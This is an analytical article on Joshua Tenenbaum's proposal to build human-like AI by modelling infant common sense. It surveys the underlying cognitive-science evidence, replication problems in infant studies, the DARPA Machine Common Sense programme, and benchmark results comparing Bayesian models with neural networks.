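# Joshua Tenenbaum's proposal to build AI by reverse-engineering the infant mind

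## What Tenenbaum proposes, and how firmly

Joshua Tenenbaum, a professor of computational cognitive science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued since the 2010s that the best way to build human-like artificial intelligence is to start with the mind of an infant. A child of eighteen months cannot read or add and has barely begun to talk, but knows that a cup out of sight is still there, can build a tower of cups, and will open a cupboard for an adult whose hands are full. Tenenbaum wants researchers to work out how that understanding operates, write it as software, and only then have the machine learn language and adult skills. The large AI companies started instead with networks that learn from huge amounts of text written by adults.

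Tenenbaum earned his doctorate at MIT in 1999 and joined its faculty in 2002. Most of his work consists of Bayesian models of thought, which treat people as combining prior knowledge with new evidence to make good guesses. He is director of science at the Quest for Intelligence, an MIT-wide initiative on human and machine intelligence.

### Turing's notebook and Spelke's infants

The idea of a child machine is as old as the field. Turing (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test, estimated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as Turing did, would need fifty years to program an adult mind by hand, if they discarded nothing. As a faster method, Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. Experimenters would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again, much as evolution does but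 using judgement instead of chance.

Turing expected the child program to be short. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He also allowed that a designer might instead give the machine a complete system of logic from the start, but later retellings tend to leave this out.

Tenenbaum keeps Turing's idea of a machine that learns like a child but rejects his assumption that the child's mind starts out like a blank notebook. Tenenbaum, Saxe and Schulz (2022), in *Developing Intelligence Mission*, presented their research plans to an MIT audience. In his part of the talk, Tenenbaum pointed out that Turing had written "presumably" when he made this assumption. Turing knew he was guessing. Developmental psychologists have since done the experiments and found far more in place at the start than he supposed. Tenenbaum also blames the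 blank-notebook assumption for the failure of earlier attempts to build a child machine, but that is his opinion and is harder to check.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Boosting AI's IQ* (2018), Tenenbaum taught a class at Harvard in 2008 with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who persuaded him that the brain comes prepared to develop certain concepts, and that nobody could fully understand human intelligence without modelling what very young children know. Spelke had found that infants have some form of understanding at two to three months that hidden objects continue to exist. Jean Piaget, who founded the study of children's thinking, had believed that this understanding came at about eight months.

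Spelke calls this early understanding core knowledge. It consists of a few separate systems, each with its own subject matter and principles. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), which Tenenbaum co-wrote, lists number, space, physics and psychology. Tenenbaum has concentrated on the last two. Intuitive physics is the everyday ability to anticipate how objects will move, fall, collide and persist. Intuitive psychology is the ability to infer people's goals, preferences and beliefs from what they do.

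Since infants cannot answer questions, psychologists time how long they look. This method, called violation of expectation, relies on the fact that babies, like adults, look longer at things that surprise them. Rebecca Saxe, an MIT neuroscientist who shared the stage with Tenenbaum in 2022, described a recent example from her laboratory. Babies of seven to nine months looked longer at a ball hanging in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, and so did babies of four to six months, who can barely handle objects. Recordings of babies at home could not have revealed this, because balls there don't hang in mid-air. Researchers still have to infer an expectation from a longer look, and hundreds of infant studies depend on that inference.

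### Why three, six and eighteen months

Three ages recur in Tenenbaum's talks. Three months comes from experiments on reaching. Wired's *It's Called Artificial Intelligence—but What Is Intelligence?* describes infants of that age who seemed puzzled when someone grabbed a ball inefficiently, as if they already expected people to act economically. Brain imaging gives some support for both three and six months. Tenenbaum and colleagues reported that Saxe, Nancy Kanwisher and their students had found early forms of the adult brain's responses to objects and people in six-month-olds, and in some cases in three-month-olds. Infants of around six months also expect a liquid to pass through a barrier that would stop a solid, according to work that Lake and colleagues review. In 2022 Tenenbaum treated the intuitive physics of a six-month-old as his least ambitious goal, followed by the mind of a child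 of one and a half and then that of a four-year-old.

Tenenbaum's choice of eighteen months is based more on demonstrations than on any measured threshold. For years he has shown audiences two videos of children of about that age. In one, a boy stacking cups gets a second, smaller stack stuck, moves a cup out of the way, and lifts his stack of two onto his stack of three. In the other, from an experiment by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, a man carrying books bumps against a closed cabinet. A toddler who has been watching walks over, opens it, and looks up at the man's face and then down at his hands, where the next action should happen. Tenenbaum interprets the glance as the toddler checking that he has understood. The videos show what a child of that age can do, but not how many children do it or how reliably.

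Funding fixed the eighteen-month limit more firmly. In 2018 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a programme called Machine Common Sense, and one strand aimed at the abilities of children from birth to eighteen months. DARPA's *Machine Common Sense* page lists the domains as objects, agents and places, which are Spelke's. The programme helped to pay for Tenenbaum's research, and the MIT Quest for Intelligence gives the same upper limit for its own infant project. The limit also has a scientific rationale. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tenenbaum said that for the first year or two children are intelligent without yet being creatures of language. At eighteen months, a child's mind has developed about as far as it does before it relies heavily on language.

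### What "reverse-engineering" means

Tenenbaum calls his method reverse-engineering the mind. In his 2018 lecture *MIT AGI*, he explained it as doing science the way an engineer would. For example, where a psychologist might describe in words how a child recognises that someone needs help, Tenenbaum wants a working computational model of the ability, precise enough to build and to test against what children do.

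Tenenbaum wants to find the principles of intelligence, not to copy people. He told Schmidt Sciences that someone who understands aerodynamics can build planes, rockets and balloons, not just big birds. Opponents of his approach often use the same comparison. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in their standard AI textbook that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds, a line that Lake and colleagues quote in a footnote. Both sides want to find the principles of intelligence, but they disagree about whether studying people is a good way to do it.

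The models are mostly probabilistic programs, computer code that describes how a situation could have come about, including the role of chance. A program for a tower of blocks would contain uncertain estimates of each block's position and weight, and rough rules for how things fall. Over several runs, the share in which the tower collapses gives the predicted chance that it will fall. The same program can be used to infer hidden facts from what happens. If a real tower stands although it fell in most runs, one might conclude that the green blocks are much heavier than the grey ones. Tenenbaum suspects that infants have something like these programs in their heads.

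This covers a starting state, but his proposal also needs a way to learn. If knowledge takes the form of programs, learning means writing and improving programs, and nobody had a method for doing that as dependable as the methods for training neural networks. Tenenbaum admitted to the class in 2018 that none of the models of infant common sense he had just shown did any real learning.

The rival approach, scaling, is to improve AI by training general-purpose networks with more data and computing power, and with little knowledge built in. Tenenbaum calls the two approaches "growing up" and "scaling up".

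### The claim from 2016 to 2026

How strongly Tenenbaum argues that AI should grow up like a child has varied with the year and the audience. He first set out the proposal in full in a paper with Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and Samuel Gershman, released as a preprint in 2016 and published in 2017. At the time, neural networks were approaching human accuracy on some tests of object recognition, and one network had matched or beaten a professional player on 29 of 49 Atari video games. Lake and colleagues argued that a machine that truly learns and thinks like a person would have to go beyond current engineering trends. One of the missing ingredients they identified was "start-up software", their name for the intuitive physics and intuitive psychology that children have before they attempt anything harder.

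Tenenbaum and his co-authors make this claim firmly but limit its scope. They call AI that takes no inspiration from the human mind "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach" and say their article has little bearing on it. They take no position on whether infants learn the start-up software or are born with it. They also expect that future neural networks may acquire intuitive physics and an understanding of other minds. A reader in 2016 could have accepted all of this and still expected machines with nothing infant-like about them to become very capable.

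Tenenbaum's language grew bolder in 2018, when MIT was looking for money. On 1 February, WBUR (2018) reported the launch of what was then called the MIT Intelligence Quest, which was expected to need hundreds of millions of dollars from donors and companies. Tenenbaum asked listeners to imagine a machine that starts off like a baby and learns like a child, and called this the oldest dream of artificial intelligence. He used nearly the same sentence for years afterwards. MacSurfer's *MIT launches MIT IQ, aims to spur human, artificial intelligence breakthroughs* also reports him saying that a three-month-old was smarter than any AI system ever built. *A plan to advance AI by exploring the minds of children* (Knight, 2018) reports that he told a conference in September that such a childlike machine would be the basis for AI "that is actually intelligent".

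Tenenbaum's lecture is a better guide to his confidence than the fund-raising launch of the same year, because in it he addressed whether the deep learning used in industry might scale all the way to human-like understanding. He said his sense was no, but explained that scaling might still get there and that he considered reverse-engineering "the highest expected route right now". Expected value weighs the worth of an outcome by its probability, so the top-ranked route may still be more likely to fail than succeed, and a lower-ranked one may succeed instead. He added that companies wanted results within about two years and were not really trying to reach human-like understanding. He was blunter on one narrower point, saying he did not think that training a deep network would capture the planning and memory for hidden objects that a one-year-old shows in play. Unlike his ranking of the routes,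 this prediction can be tested.

MIT Technology Review reported that, at the launch in March 2018, he said that within ten years people almost certainly could not build a machine that grows into intelligence like a child, that they probably could not within twenty, and that it might well not happen in our lifetimes. "That's why we call it a quest," he added. The forecast covers only machines that develop as a child does, so powerful AI built another way would not refute it. It does show that he expected little of his own approach in the short run. He still ranked that approach first, so he must have valued success very highly or expected even less of the alternatives.

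Tenenbaum did see uses for results well short of the full goal. In an interview for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he said that putting something like the mind of a one-and-a-half-year-old into existing robots would be "incredibly useful as a technology". In the lecture, he described a household robot that notices when someone needs a hand and helps without instructions, but he didn't give odds of success in either remark.

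By 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tenenbaum had softened his expected-value claim. He told an MIT audience that building a machine that grows up might not be the only bet for real, general AI, "but it could be our best bet". He also said that AI had not reached the level of a child of one and a half. At an MIT symposium in the autumn of 2024, he said that a child is the only known system that reliably grows into full human intelligence from less, and that understanding how would give AI researchers a roadmap, and maybe even a kind of scaling of its own. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published these remarks in November 2025.

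Tenenbaum has used the word "scaling" in his titles for years. *MIT Quest for Intelligence Launch*, a page from his research centre, CBMM, lists his talk of 1 March 2018 as "Scaling AI the Human Way". He called his keynote at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society on 1 August 2025 "Scaling Intelligence the Human Way", and turned it into an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) is still sceptical that scaling is the best route, but he now calls it "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars". He asks that others also bet on systems that grow up, and concedes that these are not nearly as far along. He also uses the products of scaling in his recent prototypes, where a language model turns words into probabilistic programs, which then do the reasoning.

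Tenenbaum has changed the goal of the proposal as well as the odds he gives it. In 2022 he presented it as the best bet for reaching general AI. In the essay, he doubts only that scaling is the best way to understand the brain or to build machines with "truly human-like intelligence", and he expects scaling to keep producing economic gains. This is close to the limited scope of the 2016 proposal, in which he and his co-authors set aside AI that ignores the human mind. Ten years later, that kind of AI is the dominant approach, and he has to explain why anyone should fund a second one.

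## The case for starting with infants

Tenenbaum starts his case for a second approach by noting that a child is the only known system that reliably grows into full human intelligence. In his 2022 talk with colleagues, he added that children do this safely. One working example shows that a route to human intelligence exists, but not that it is the best route or which features of a child make it possible. So Tenenbaum also needs to explain how children's minds differ from the systems AI companies build.

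### Growing up and scaling up

Tenenbaum told Schmidt Sciences that "growing up" differs from "scaling up" in three ways. One is when intelligence appears. In scaling, a network practises something simple, such as predicting the next word, and intelligence emerges if the network and its data are big enough. He objects that nobody fully understands why these abilities emerge or when they will fail. Children, he says, have a kind of intelligence from the beginning and use it to learn. In his 2026 essay, he says the same of mice, which are hard to trap even though they have no language and their brains are about a thousand times smaller than ours.

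Lake and colleagues give two reasons why early abilities matter so much. An ability that an infant already has is available for everything the child learns later, and the earlier an ability appears, the more likely it is that later abilities depend on it. Early appearance doesn't guarantee that later abilities will depend on it, since newborns also have reflexes that fade within months.

Another difference, according to Tenenbaum, is that a trained network does well when a situation resembles its training data, while a person can build a model of a new situation and work out what would follow. His example is COVID. Epidemiologists had no data on the disease at first, but they could make reasonable guesses from models of how epidemics spread.

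Lake and colleagues had made a similar point with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network from 2015 played for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as a professional player had practised, and reached less than 10% of the professional's score. Improved networks reached 96%, but still needed many hours of play. Tenenbaum and Ullman each watched about two minutes of expert play and matched the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch to a new goal at once, such as getting the lowest possible score or only just beating a friend. But Tenenbaum and Ullman were adults with decades of experience of objects and games, so their scores show how much prior knowledge helps but not where it came from.

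The remaining difference is that children can think before they learn language, whereas scaling relies on training on language to produce the ability to think. Language models train on hundreds of human lifetimes of text, perhaps far more, while a child of three or four can already hold a conversation. Tenenbaum's explanation is that children attach words to things they already understand. A child who knows that people have goals, for instance, can more easily learn what "want" means.

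Infants can clearly do intelligent things before they can talk, but it is less clear that this is why they learn to talk so quickly. Children also see and touch what adults are talking about, adults adjust their speech to them, and children may have a talent specifically for language. The speed of learning alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The game engine in the head

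Tenenbaum's explanation of how minds model the physical world comes from video games. Games use a physics engine, software that tracks each object's position, speed and weight and calculates where everything will be a moment later. Ullman, Spelke, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Mind Games* that people have something similar in their heads.

A game engine takes many shortcuts, which may include treating a complicated object as a simple box when checking for collisions and ignoring objects at rest until something hits them. Its results only have to look right for a second or two, but they have to arrive in time for the player to react. Ullman and colleagues argue that brains face much the same demands.

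According to this theory, you judge how stable a tower of blocks is by mentally simulating what will happen to it a few times. Each simulation starts from a slightly different guess at where the blocks are and may include a slight push. The more blocks fall in the simulations, the less stable the tower looks to you.

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, tested this on adults. Thirteen people looked at 60 simulated towers of ten blocks and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each would fall. They rated every tower six times. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers removed the uncertainty by giving the engine the exact position of every block, the correlation dropped to 0.64.

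The exact engine was always right about the towers, while people were right only 66% of the time. The noisy engine matched people's judgments better because it reproduced their mistakes. For example, people rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable, although it would stand. The noisy engine made the same error because the tower would fall if any block were slightly out of place.

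The researchers had chosen the amount of noise that gave the best fit, so the 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. Their other experiments are a harder test. With the same settings, the model predicted to within 45 degrees which way people thought a tower would fall for 89% of towers. In another experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would land on the floor. Few people can have practised that question, but the correlation was still 0.89, with a stronger push built into the model. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgment used about three to seven simulations.

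The rival explanation was that people had learned which features, such as height, make a tower look unsteady. Battaglia and colleagues found that combinations of such features predicted people's judgments less well in every experiment. Lake and colleagues also describe a neural network from Facebook that learned to judge towers from images. It matched people on photographs of real blocks, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 examples to answer one question about stacks of two to four cubes.

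This is good evidence that people's physical judgments are flexible and take uncertainty into account, but weaker evidence that people run simulations. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* presents evidence that the mind has a special resource for physical reasoning, but points out that a general enough set of rules might work about as well as a simulator. According to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, recent experiments suggest that people sometimes rely on quick, inflexible habits instead. Ullman and colleagues accept that simulation cannot fully explain physical reasoning, since people find it hard to picture how spinning objects will move.

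All the participants in the tower study were adults, but the proposal is about infants. Tenenbaum (2018), in *Computational Models of Cognition*, told students that his laboratory mostly tests adults because they provide more data more quickly, and that he thinks it is studying basically the same thing. This similarity is an assumption, so his argument also needs evidence from infants.

Some of the evidence comes from *Pure reasoning in 12-month-old infants as probabilistic inference* (Téglás, Vul and colleagues, 2011), which Tenenbaum again co-authored. One-year-olds watched objects of different colours bounce around in a container like a gumball machine. A screen then briefly hid the objects, and one came out. The researchers varied the number of objects of each colour, how far each object was from the exit when the screen hid it, and how long the objects stayed hidden. After a very short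 wait, the object nearest the exit is the most likely to emerge. After a longer wait, the objects have had time to mix, so the one that emerges is more likely to be the more common colour.

The babies looked longer at outcomes the model rated less likely. Tenenbaum says that other researchers had already linked looking time to probability, but that this was the first study to do so with a quantitative model. In *Babies Are Capable of Complex Reasoning*, he told Live Science that infants' knowledge of objects is "not a gut feeling" but some kind of rational reasoning about probability. The results fit that description, but they would also fit a baby who tracked number and distance in some simpler way, without simulating anything.

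The game-engine theory can also explain some mistakes infants make. If a toy duck goes behind a screen and a truck comes out, ten-month-olds do not seem to expect the duck to still be there. Ullman and colleagues suggest that infants may track a rough body for each object, as a game engine does, and that the duck and the truck have similar ones.

### Working backwards from actions

For understanding people, Tenenbaum uses inverse planning. Planning starts with a goal and finds a sensible way to reach it. Inverse planning starts with what someone did and asks which goal would make it sensible. In symbols, it is Bayes' rule:

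P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The term before it is how likely a person with that goal would be to act this way. Multiplying the two terms for each possible goal and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probability of each goal after seeing the actions.

The model predicts how someone with a given goal would act by assuming that people tend to choose the action with the highest utility, which is its reward minus its cost. Reaching a goal brings a large reward and each step towards it has a small cost, so people usually take short paths. They sometimes take longer ones because they change their minds or are wrong about where things are.

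People also consider beliefs when they explain what someone does. In one of Tenenbaum's experiments with adults, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks around the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that the student wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck is in sight. The walk makes sense only if the student hoped to find one around the corner. Tenenbaum reports that the model produced the same inference and matched people's judgments in most of the dozens of other scenarios.

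Shari Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke looked for a simple version of this reasoning in ten-month-olds and published the results in 2017. In the animations they used, as described by MIT Technology Review, a red character jumps over a low wall to reach a blue character but refuses to jump a medium one. It climbs a high wall to reach a yellow character. Then red stands between the two with no walls in the way. The babies looked longer when red went to blue, as if they had expected it to choose yellow.

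The model's reasoning is easy to follow with some invented numbers. Let the low, medium and high walls cost 1, 2 and 3. Red pays 1 for blue but will not pay 2, so blue is worth something between 1 and 2, say 1.5. Red pays 3 for yellow, so yellow must be worth more than 3, say 3.5. Without walls, both cost the same to reach and the difference in utility is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. A common formula for choices that are sensible but not perfectly predictable, the logistic rule, turns this difference into a probability:

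P(yellow) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88

So red should choose blue only about 12% of the time. One way to measure surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of an event's probability, which is about 3 bits for a choice of blue and 0.2 bits for a choice of yellow. The model therefore predicts that infants will look longer when red chooses blue, and the researchers found this.

The results were similar when red had to climb ramps or jump across gaps, so the babies were not just responding to the height of the walls. But any rule that links more effort with a stronger preference would predict the same results. Babies might even have associated yellow with red's most energetic movements, without any idea of what red wanted.

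Lake and colleagues argue that simple rules of this kind soon become unmanageable. Suppose one character blocks another's way to a box. An observer could follow the rule that blocking is bad. But if the box contains something dangerous, the blocker is helping, unless the other character knows about the danger and still wants to open it. Each new detail requires another exception to the rule, while a model of goals and beliefs can handle all of these cases. This is a strong argument about adults and older children. Ten-month-olds may not understand the complicated cases, and if they don't, simple rules could be enough.

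### Whether the infant evidence holds up

Some developmental psychologists doubt that looking times can support such rich conclusions. Marshall Haith argued in the 1990s that babies may look longer at an event because it looks newer or more interesting, not because it breaks a rule they know. Careful researchers compare events that are equally new, but it is hard to rule out every difference a baby might notice. This objection is weaker against the Téglás experiment, because the model predicted looking times across many combinations of number, distance and delay, and a general liking for novelty would have to produce the same pattern to explain the results.

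Researchers have tested one famous finding, about how infants judge others, much more thoroughly. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old babies a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, most babies reached for the helper. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the ability to judge others by their behavior is innate.

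Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced after reaching the top, and babies might like whichever character they associate with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with new experiments that tested both explanations. She found that babies' preference for helpers depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which bouncing would not explain.

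Other laboratories could not reproduce the preference itself. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories. They had usable results from 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Those who saw the climber chose the helper 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

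Babies may still prefer helpers in other situations. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports this preference in a story about a ball instead of a hill, measured by where the babies looked instead of what they reached for. But the hill experiment now gives little support to the idea that infants judge characters by their behaviour. Lake and colleagues had cited Hamlin's research when they wrote that babies begin to tell antisocial characters from neutral ones at about three months.

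This weakens one part of Tenenbaum's case. The experiments on objects and on effort tested different abilities, so their results could hold even if the helper result is wrong. Toddlers who open a cupboard for an adult are also much older than the babies in the hill experiment. Still, the hill experiment was well known and much later research built on it. Its effect disappeared when many laboratories repeated it, which is a reason to be cautious about other infant findings until they have been tested on a similar scale.

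### Built in, or only early

Even if infants understand objects and people, they may have learned to. Some expectations clearly develop during the first year. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes an experiment in which five-month-olds' looking suggested that they expected an object speeding up on a slope to keep speeding up, whichever way the slope ran. By seven months, babies' looking fit what adults would expect. Ullman and colleagues describe a longer sequence for support. At first babies seem to think that any contact is enough to hold an object up. They then learn that the position and amount of contact matter, and at about twelve and a half months they start to take the object's shape into account.

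Ullman and colleagues conclude that a complete physics engine at birth would not fit these findings. They suggest that infants may start with, or quickly acquire, only the basic categories, such as objects and forces, and learn the details from experience. Like the 2016 proposal, their theory allows the basics to be either innate or learned early. Tenenbaum has also worked on how infants could learn the basics. In *Babies can perform sophisticated analyses of how the physical world should behave* (2011), he told Medical Xpress that they could be "learned surprisingly early from fairly minimal experience", though he called the idea very speculative.

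Much of Tenenbaum's case requires only that children understand objects and goals early, whether that understanding evolved or was learned in the first few months of life. If a one-year-old has this understanding, it can help with learning language. It can also be a useful target for engineers, and researchers can test a model of it against children's behaviour without knowing how the children acquired it.

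Tenenbaum's claim that intelligence is "what we start with", not the result of learning, depends on infants' basic knowledge being innate. So does using infants as a reason for programmers to write that knowledge in by hand. If babies learn physics by watching the world for a few months, a machine might learn it the same way, and a general-purpose network trained on the right data would be an obvious candidate. Tenenbaum could reply that babies learn from far less data than networks need. But that would be a reason to copy how infants learn, which his models of infant common sense did not yet include.

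## What the infant programme built

DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), the programme's call for proposals, let each team choose how a machine would get an infant's knowledge, from building it in with ready-made models to learning everything from scratch. Whichever approach a team chose, after four years its system was supposed to have the cognitive abilities of an eighteen-month-old, though it could acquire them in a different order from a child.

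### DARPA's tests

A second strand of DARPA's programme took a very different approach, paying for systems that would pick up common sense by reading the web and then answer questions about everyday life. For the infant strand, DARPA took milestones from decades of experiments on infants' understanding of objects, agents and places, and asked for tests at three levels. In prediction tests, a system watches a video and produces a surprise signal, which evaluators compare with infants' looking times. In learning tests, it has to work out the properties of a new object, agent or place, and in problem-solving tests it has to act.

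DARPA set yearly targets for the share of milestones at which a system should match human performance:

| Year | Prediction | Learning from experience | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – | – |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | – |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% |

A team could therefore meet every target and still fall short of an eighteen-month-old on half of the problem-solving milestones.

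Developmental psychologists helped design the tests. Babies come to a laboratory with months of experience of the world but no practice at the experiment. To imitate this, Moore, Oakes and colleagues gave the teams software that made practice scenes without some of the shapes and movements in the real tests, as they describe in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*. The software made only plausible scenes, though the teams could also train their systems on other data.

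In one test, an object crosses a room, sometimes passing behind two screens. In the impossible version, it vanishes partway and reappears where it would have been had it kept moving. The evaluators varied the object's path, the screens and whether the object was familiar, to see which of these caused a failure.

On average, the systems judged possible events more accurately when the object stayed in view and when it moved in a straight line instead of an arc. Every system was more likely to rate a possible event as implausible than to rate an impossible one as plausible, a bias the evaluators had found in all their tests of object understanding so far. Many other tests would miss this bias because they only require a system to pick the odder of two scenes, which it can do even if it rates both as implausible.

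These findings came from the middle of the programme, and Moore and colleagues were describing their tests, not reporting which teams had passed them. The findings therefore cannot show how close anyone came to DARPA's targets. The robot experiments that DARPA (2022) publicised, in which systems trained only in simulation got better at grasping objects and adapting to obstacles, cannot show this either. Moore's talk *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence* was billed as a post-mortem of the programme, but it concentrated on the tests and on what experimental psychology can offer AI. The best evidence of the teams' scores is the research they published during the programme.

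### Objects and agents

In about 2019, Tenenbaum's group built a test of physical surprise and a model called ADEPT, a minimal version of the game engine in the head. A neural network picks out the objects in a video, and the engine then estimates several possible positions and paths for each object, even behind a screen. When the video doesn't match these estimates, the model produces a surprise signal. If a screen swings through the place where a ball should be, for example, the signal rises when the ball fails to block the screen and again when the ball reappears.

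Tenenbaum and colleagues reported that ADEPT's surprise scores matched people's fairly well and that general-purpose networks did worse. Tenenbaum called parts of the model "hacky". He said the comparison gave some evidence for the approach over a generic network, but could not show what else was right or wrong with the approach.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a system understands agents, using 8,400 short animations based on infant experiments. The system first watches how a character behaves, such as going to one object and ignoring another, or jumping a wall to reach a goal. It then sees the same character do something expected or something surprising. Its score is the share of expected and surprising video pairs in which it rates the surprising one as more surprising, so guessing would give 50%.

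The researchers compared a Bayesian planner with a neural network. The planner combined inverse planning with a physics engine. It estimated what the character wanted and how much effort mattered to it, predicted a path, and measured how far the real path differed from the prediction. The neural network learned to predict paths from training videos.

After training on every kind of trial, the planner scored 96% and the network 90%, while a typical adult scored 91%. When the researchers left one type of trial out of the training and tested the systems on it, the planner still scored 94%, but the network fell to 65%. In one held-out type, the surprising video showed a character passing through a wall. The network got 5% of those pairs right, so it almost always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than taking a possible route.

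This is good evidence that the planner's built-in knowledge carries over to new situations, but the researchers made its job easier. In the main results, they gave both systems the exact position of everything in the scene instead of making them work it out from the video. They also built into the planner the principles that the test measures, such as that characters pursue objects and avoid unnecessary effort. The planner's score shows that these principles are enough to pass the test when they are built in.

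The network's failure is also weaker evidence against learning than it looks, because the network had only 1,920 training trials. Shu and colleagues wrote that training from scratch on their data would not work, and suggested that learning from a wider variety of scenes might help. Their experiment did not test what a network could learn from much more data.

### Testing the babies

At about the same time, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) introduced the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, a test with much simpler animations in which basic shapes move around a grid seen from above. Brenden Lake, lead author of the 2016 proposal, was one of the researchers. The neural networks they tested did not reason as infants were thought to.

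*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022), co-authored by Tenenbaum, presents a model that estimates which object each character prefers and how efficiently it moves. Suppose the model starts neutral between a red and a blue object, as if it had already seen the character choose each once. The character then goes to blue in all eight introductory scenes. Counting the two imagined choices, the character has chosen blue nine times out of ten, so the model gives blue a 90% chance in the next scene and rates a choice of red as highly surprising.

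For movement, the model uses this rule:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × Q)

Q is the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal if the character starts with that action, so lower-cost routes have a higher Q. β is the character's efficiency. At β = 0 the character moves at random, and as β rises it keeps more closely to the lowest-cost route. The model estimates β from the observed actions, so it can adjust to a character that wanders.

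The model scored between 94.9% and 99.7% on every part of the test. On preferences it scored 99.7%, while the best network scored 48.3%, about the same as guessing. As with AGENT, the researchers gave the model exact positions, and they also wrote the rules of the grid world into it. They said the main drawback of such models is that people have to build in this information, which gets harder as the setting becomes more realistic.

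The following year, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) reported babies' results on the tasks in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*. In the main experiment, 58 eleven-month-olds watched the animations at home over Zoom, and 32 completed all six tasks. The infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two tasks. In one, a character went to a different object from the one it had always chosen, and this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). In the other, a character took a needlessly long path.

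In the other four tasks, the babies' looking times did not differ reliably. For example, they did not seem to expect a new character to have its own preferences, or to find it odd when a character fetched a key it no longer needed. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that some of the animations may have confused the babies. The key was unfamiliar, and the new character may have held their attention just because it was new.

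The three neural networks in the study behaved very little like the babies. A dummy model that registered no surprise at any event matched the babies' looking times better than any of the networks did.

The Bayesian model scored 98.5% on the tasks with the key and 99.2% on those with a new character, where eleven-month-olds showed no reliable expectation. The test's designers had based the right answers on earlier infant research, so the model matched their summary of what infants know. To match the babies who took the test, a model would also have to show no reliable expectation on tasks like these.

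### Where the 98% comes from

MIT has described the results in stronger terms. MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President 2022–2023* (2023) credits Tenenbaum's team with the first solution of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. In November 2025, an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported that an MIT group led by Vikash Mansinghka, head of MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project, had achieved a 98% success rate in a DARPA competition to build machines with an infant's common sense. The article describes the group's model as a combination of Bayesian inverse planning and a Theory of Mind neural network, but does not name a test, paper or year.

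AGENT compared those two methods as competitors. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) also presents them as two models "representing different approaches to the problem". Neither scored 98% overall.

The Bayesian model of 2022 is a better match. Mansinghka co-wrote the paper, DARPA paid for the work through Machine Common Sense, and a variant did about as well on the programme's own 3D version of the test. The model averages 97.9% over all eleven results that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list, or 98.6% over the five main groups of tasks. But they give no overall score, and their model contains no Theory of Mind network, so it is a likely but unconfirmed source of the 98%.

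If this is the source, the figure dates from 2022 and measures only how often a model picked the odder of two scenes about agents in a simple world. It would not cover the other abilities of an eighteen-month-old that DARPA wanted, such as understanding objects, learning from experience and solving problems.

### From benchmarks to babies

Tenenbaum acknowledged these limits in his 2022 talk. By then there were several tests of infant-like physics and psychology, but no model could handle more than one without retraining, though babies can watch all of them without special preparation. He also said that most of the progress concerned the knowledge infants start with, and that little of it was "really learning".

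Moving from animations to ordinary video has taken longer. MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President year ended June 30, 2025* (2025) lists the design of models that can extract a 3D scene from real video and predict, as people do, what will happen. It describes them as the first of their kind, intended as general models of adult and infant thinking.

The project has made more practical progress in testing babies. Saxe estimated in 2022 that each data point took researchers an hour and a half with the traditional method, including recruiting families and coding videos by hand. The team moved experiments online, trained parents to run them at home, and developed software called iCatcher to track where a baby is looking. Saxe expected these changes to make the work at least 12 times faster. One of her later studies, on how babies divide their attention between new and familiar animals,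 included 144 babies. Larger samples should help settle which findings about infants are reliable, and the quality of any model of infants depends on those findings.

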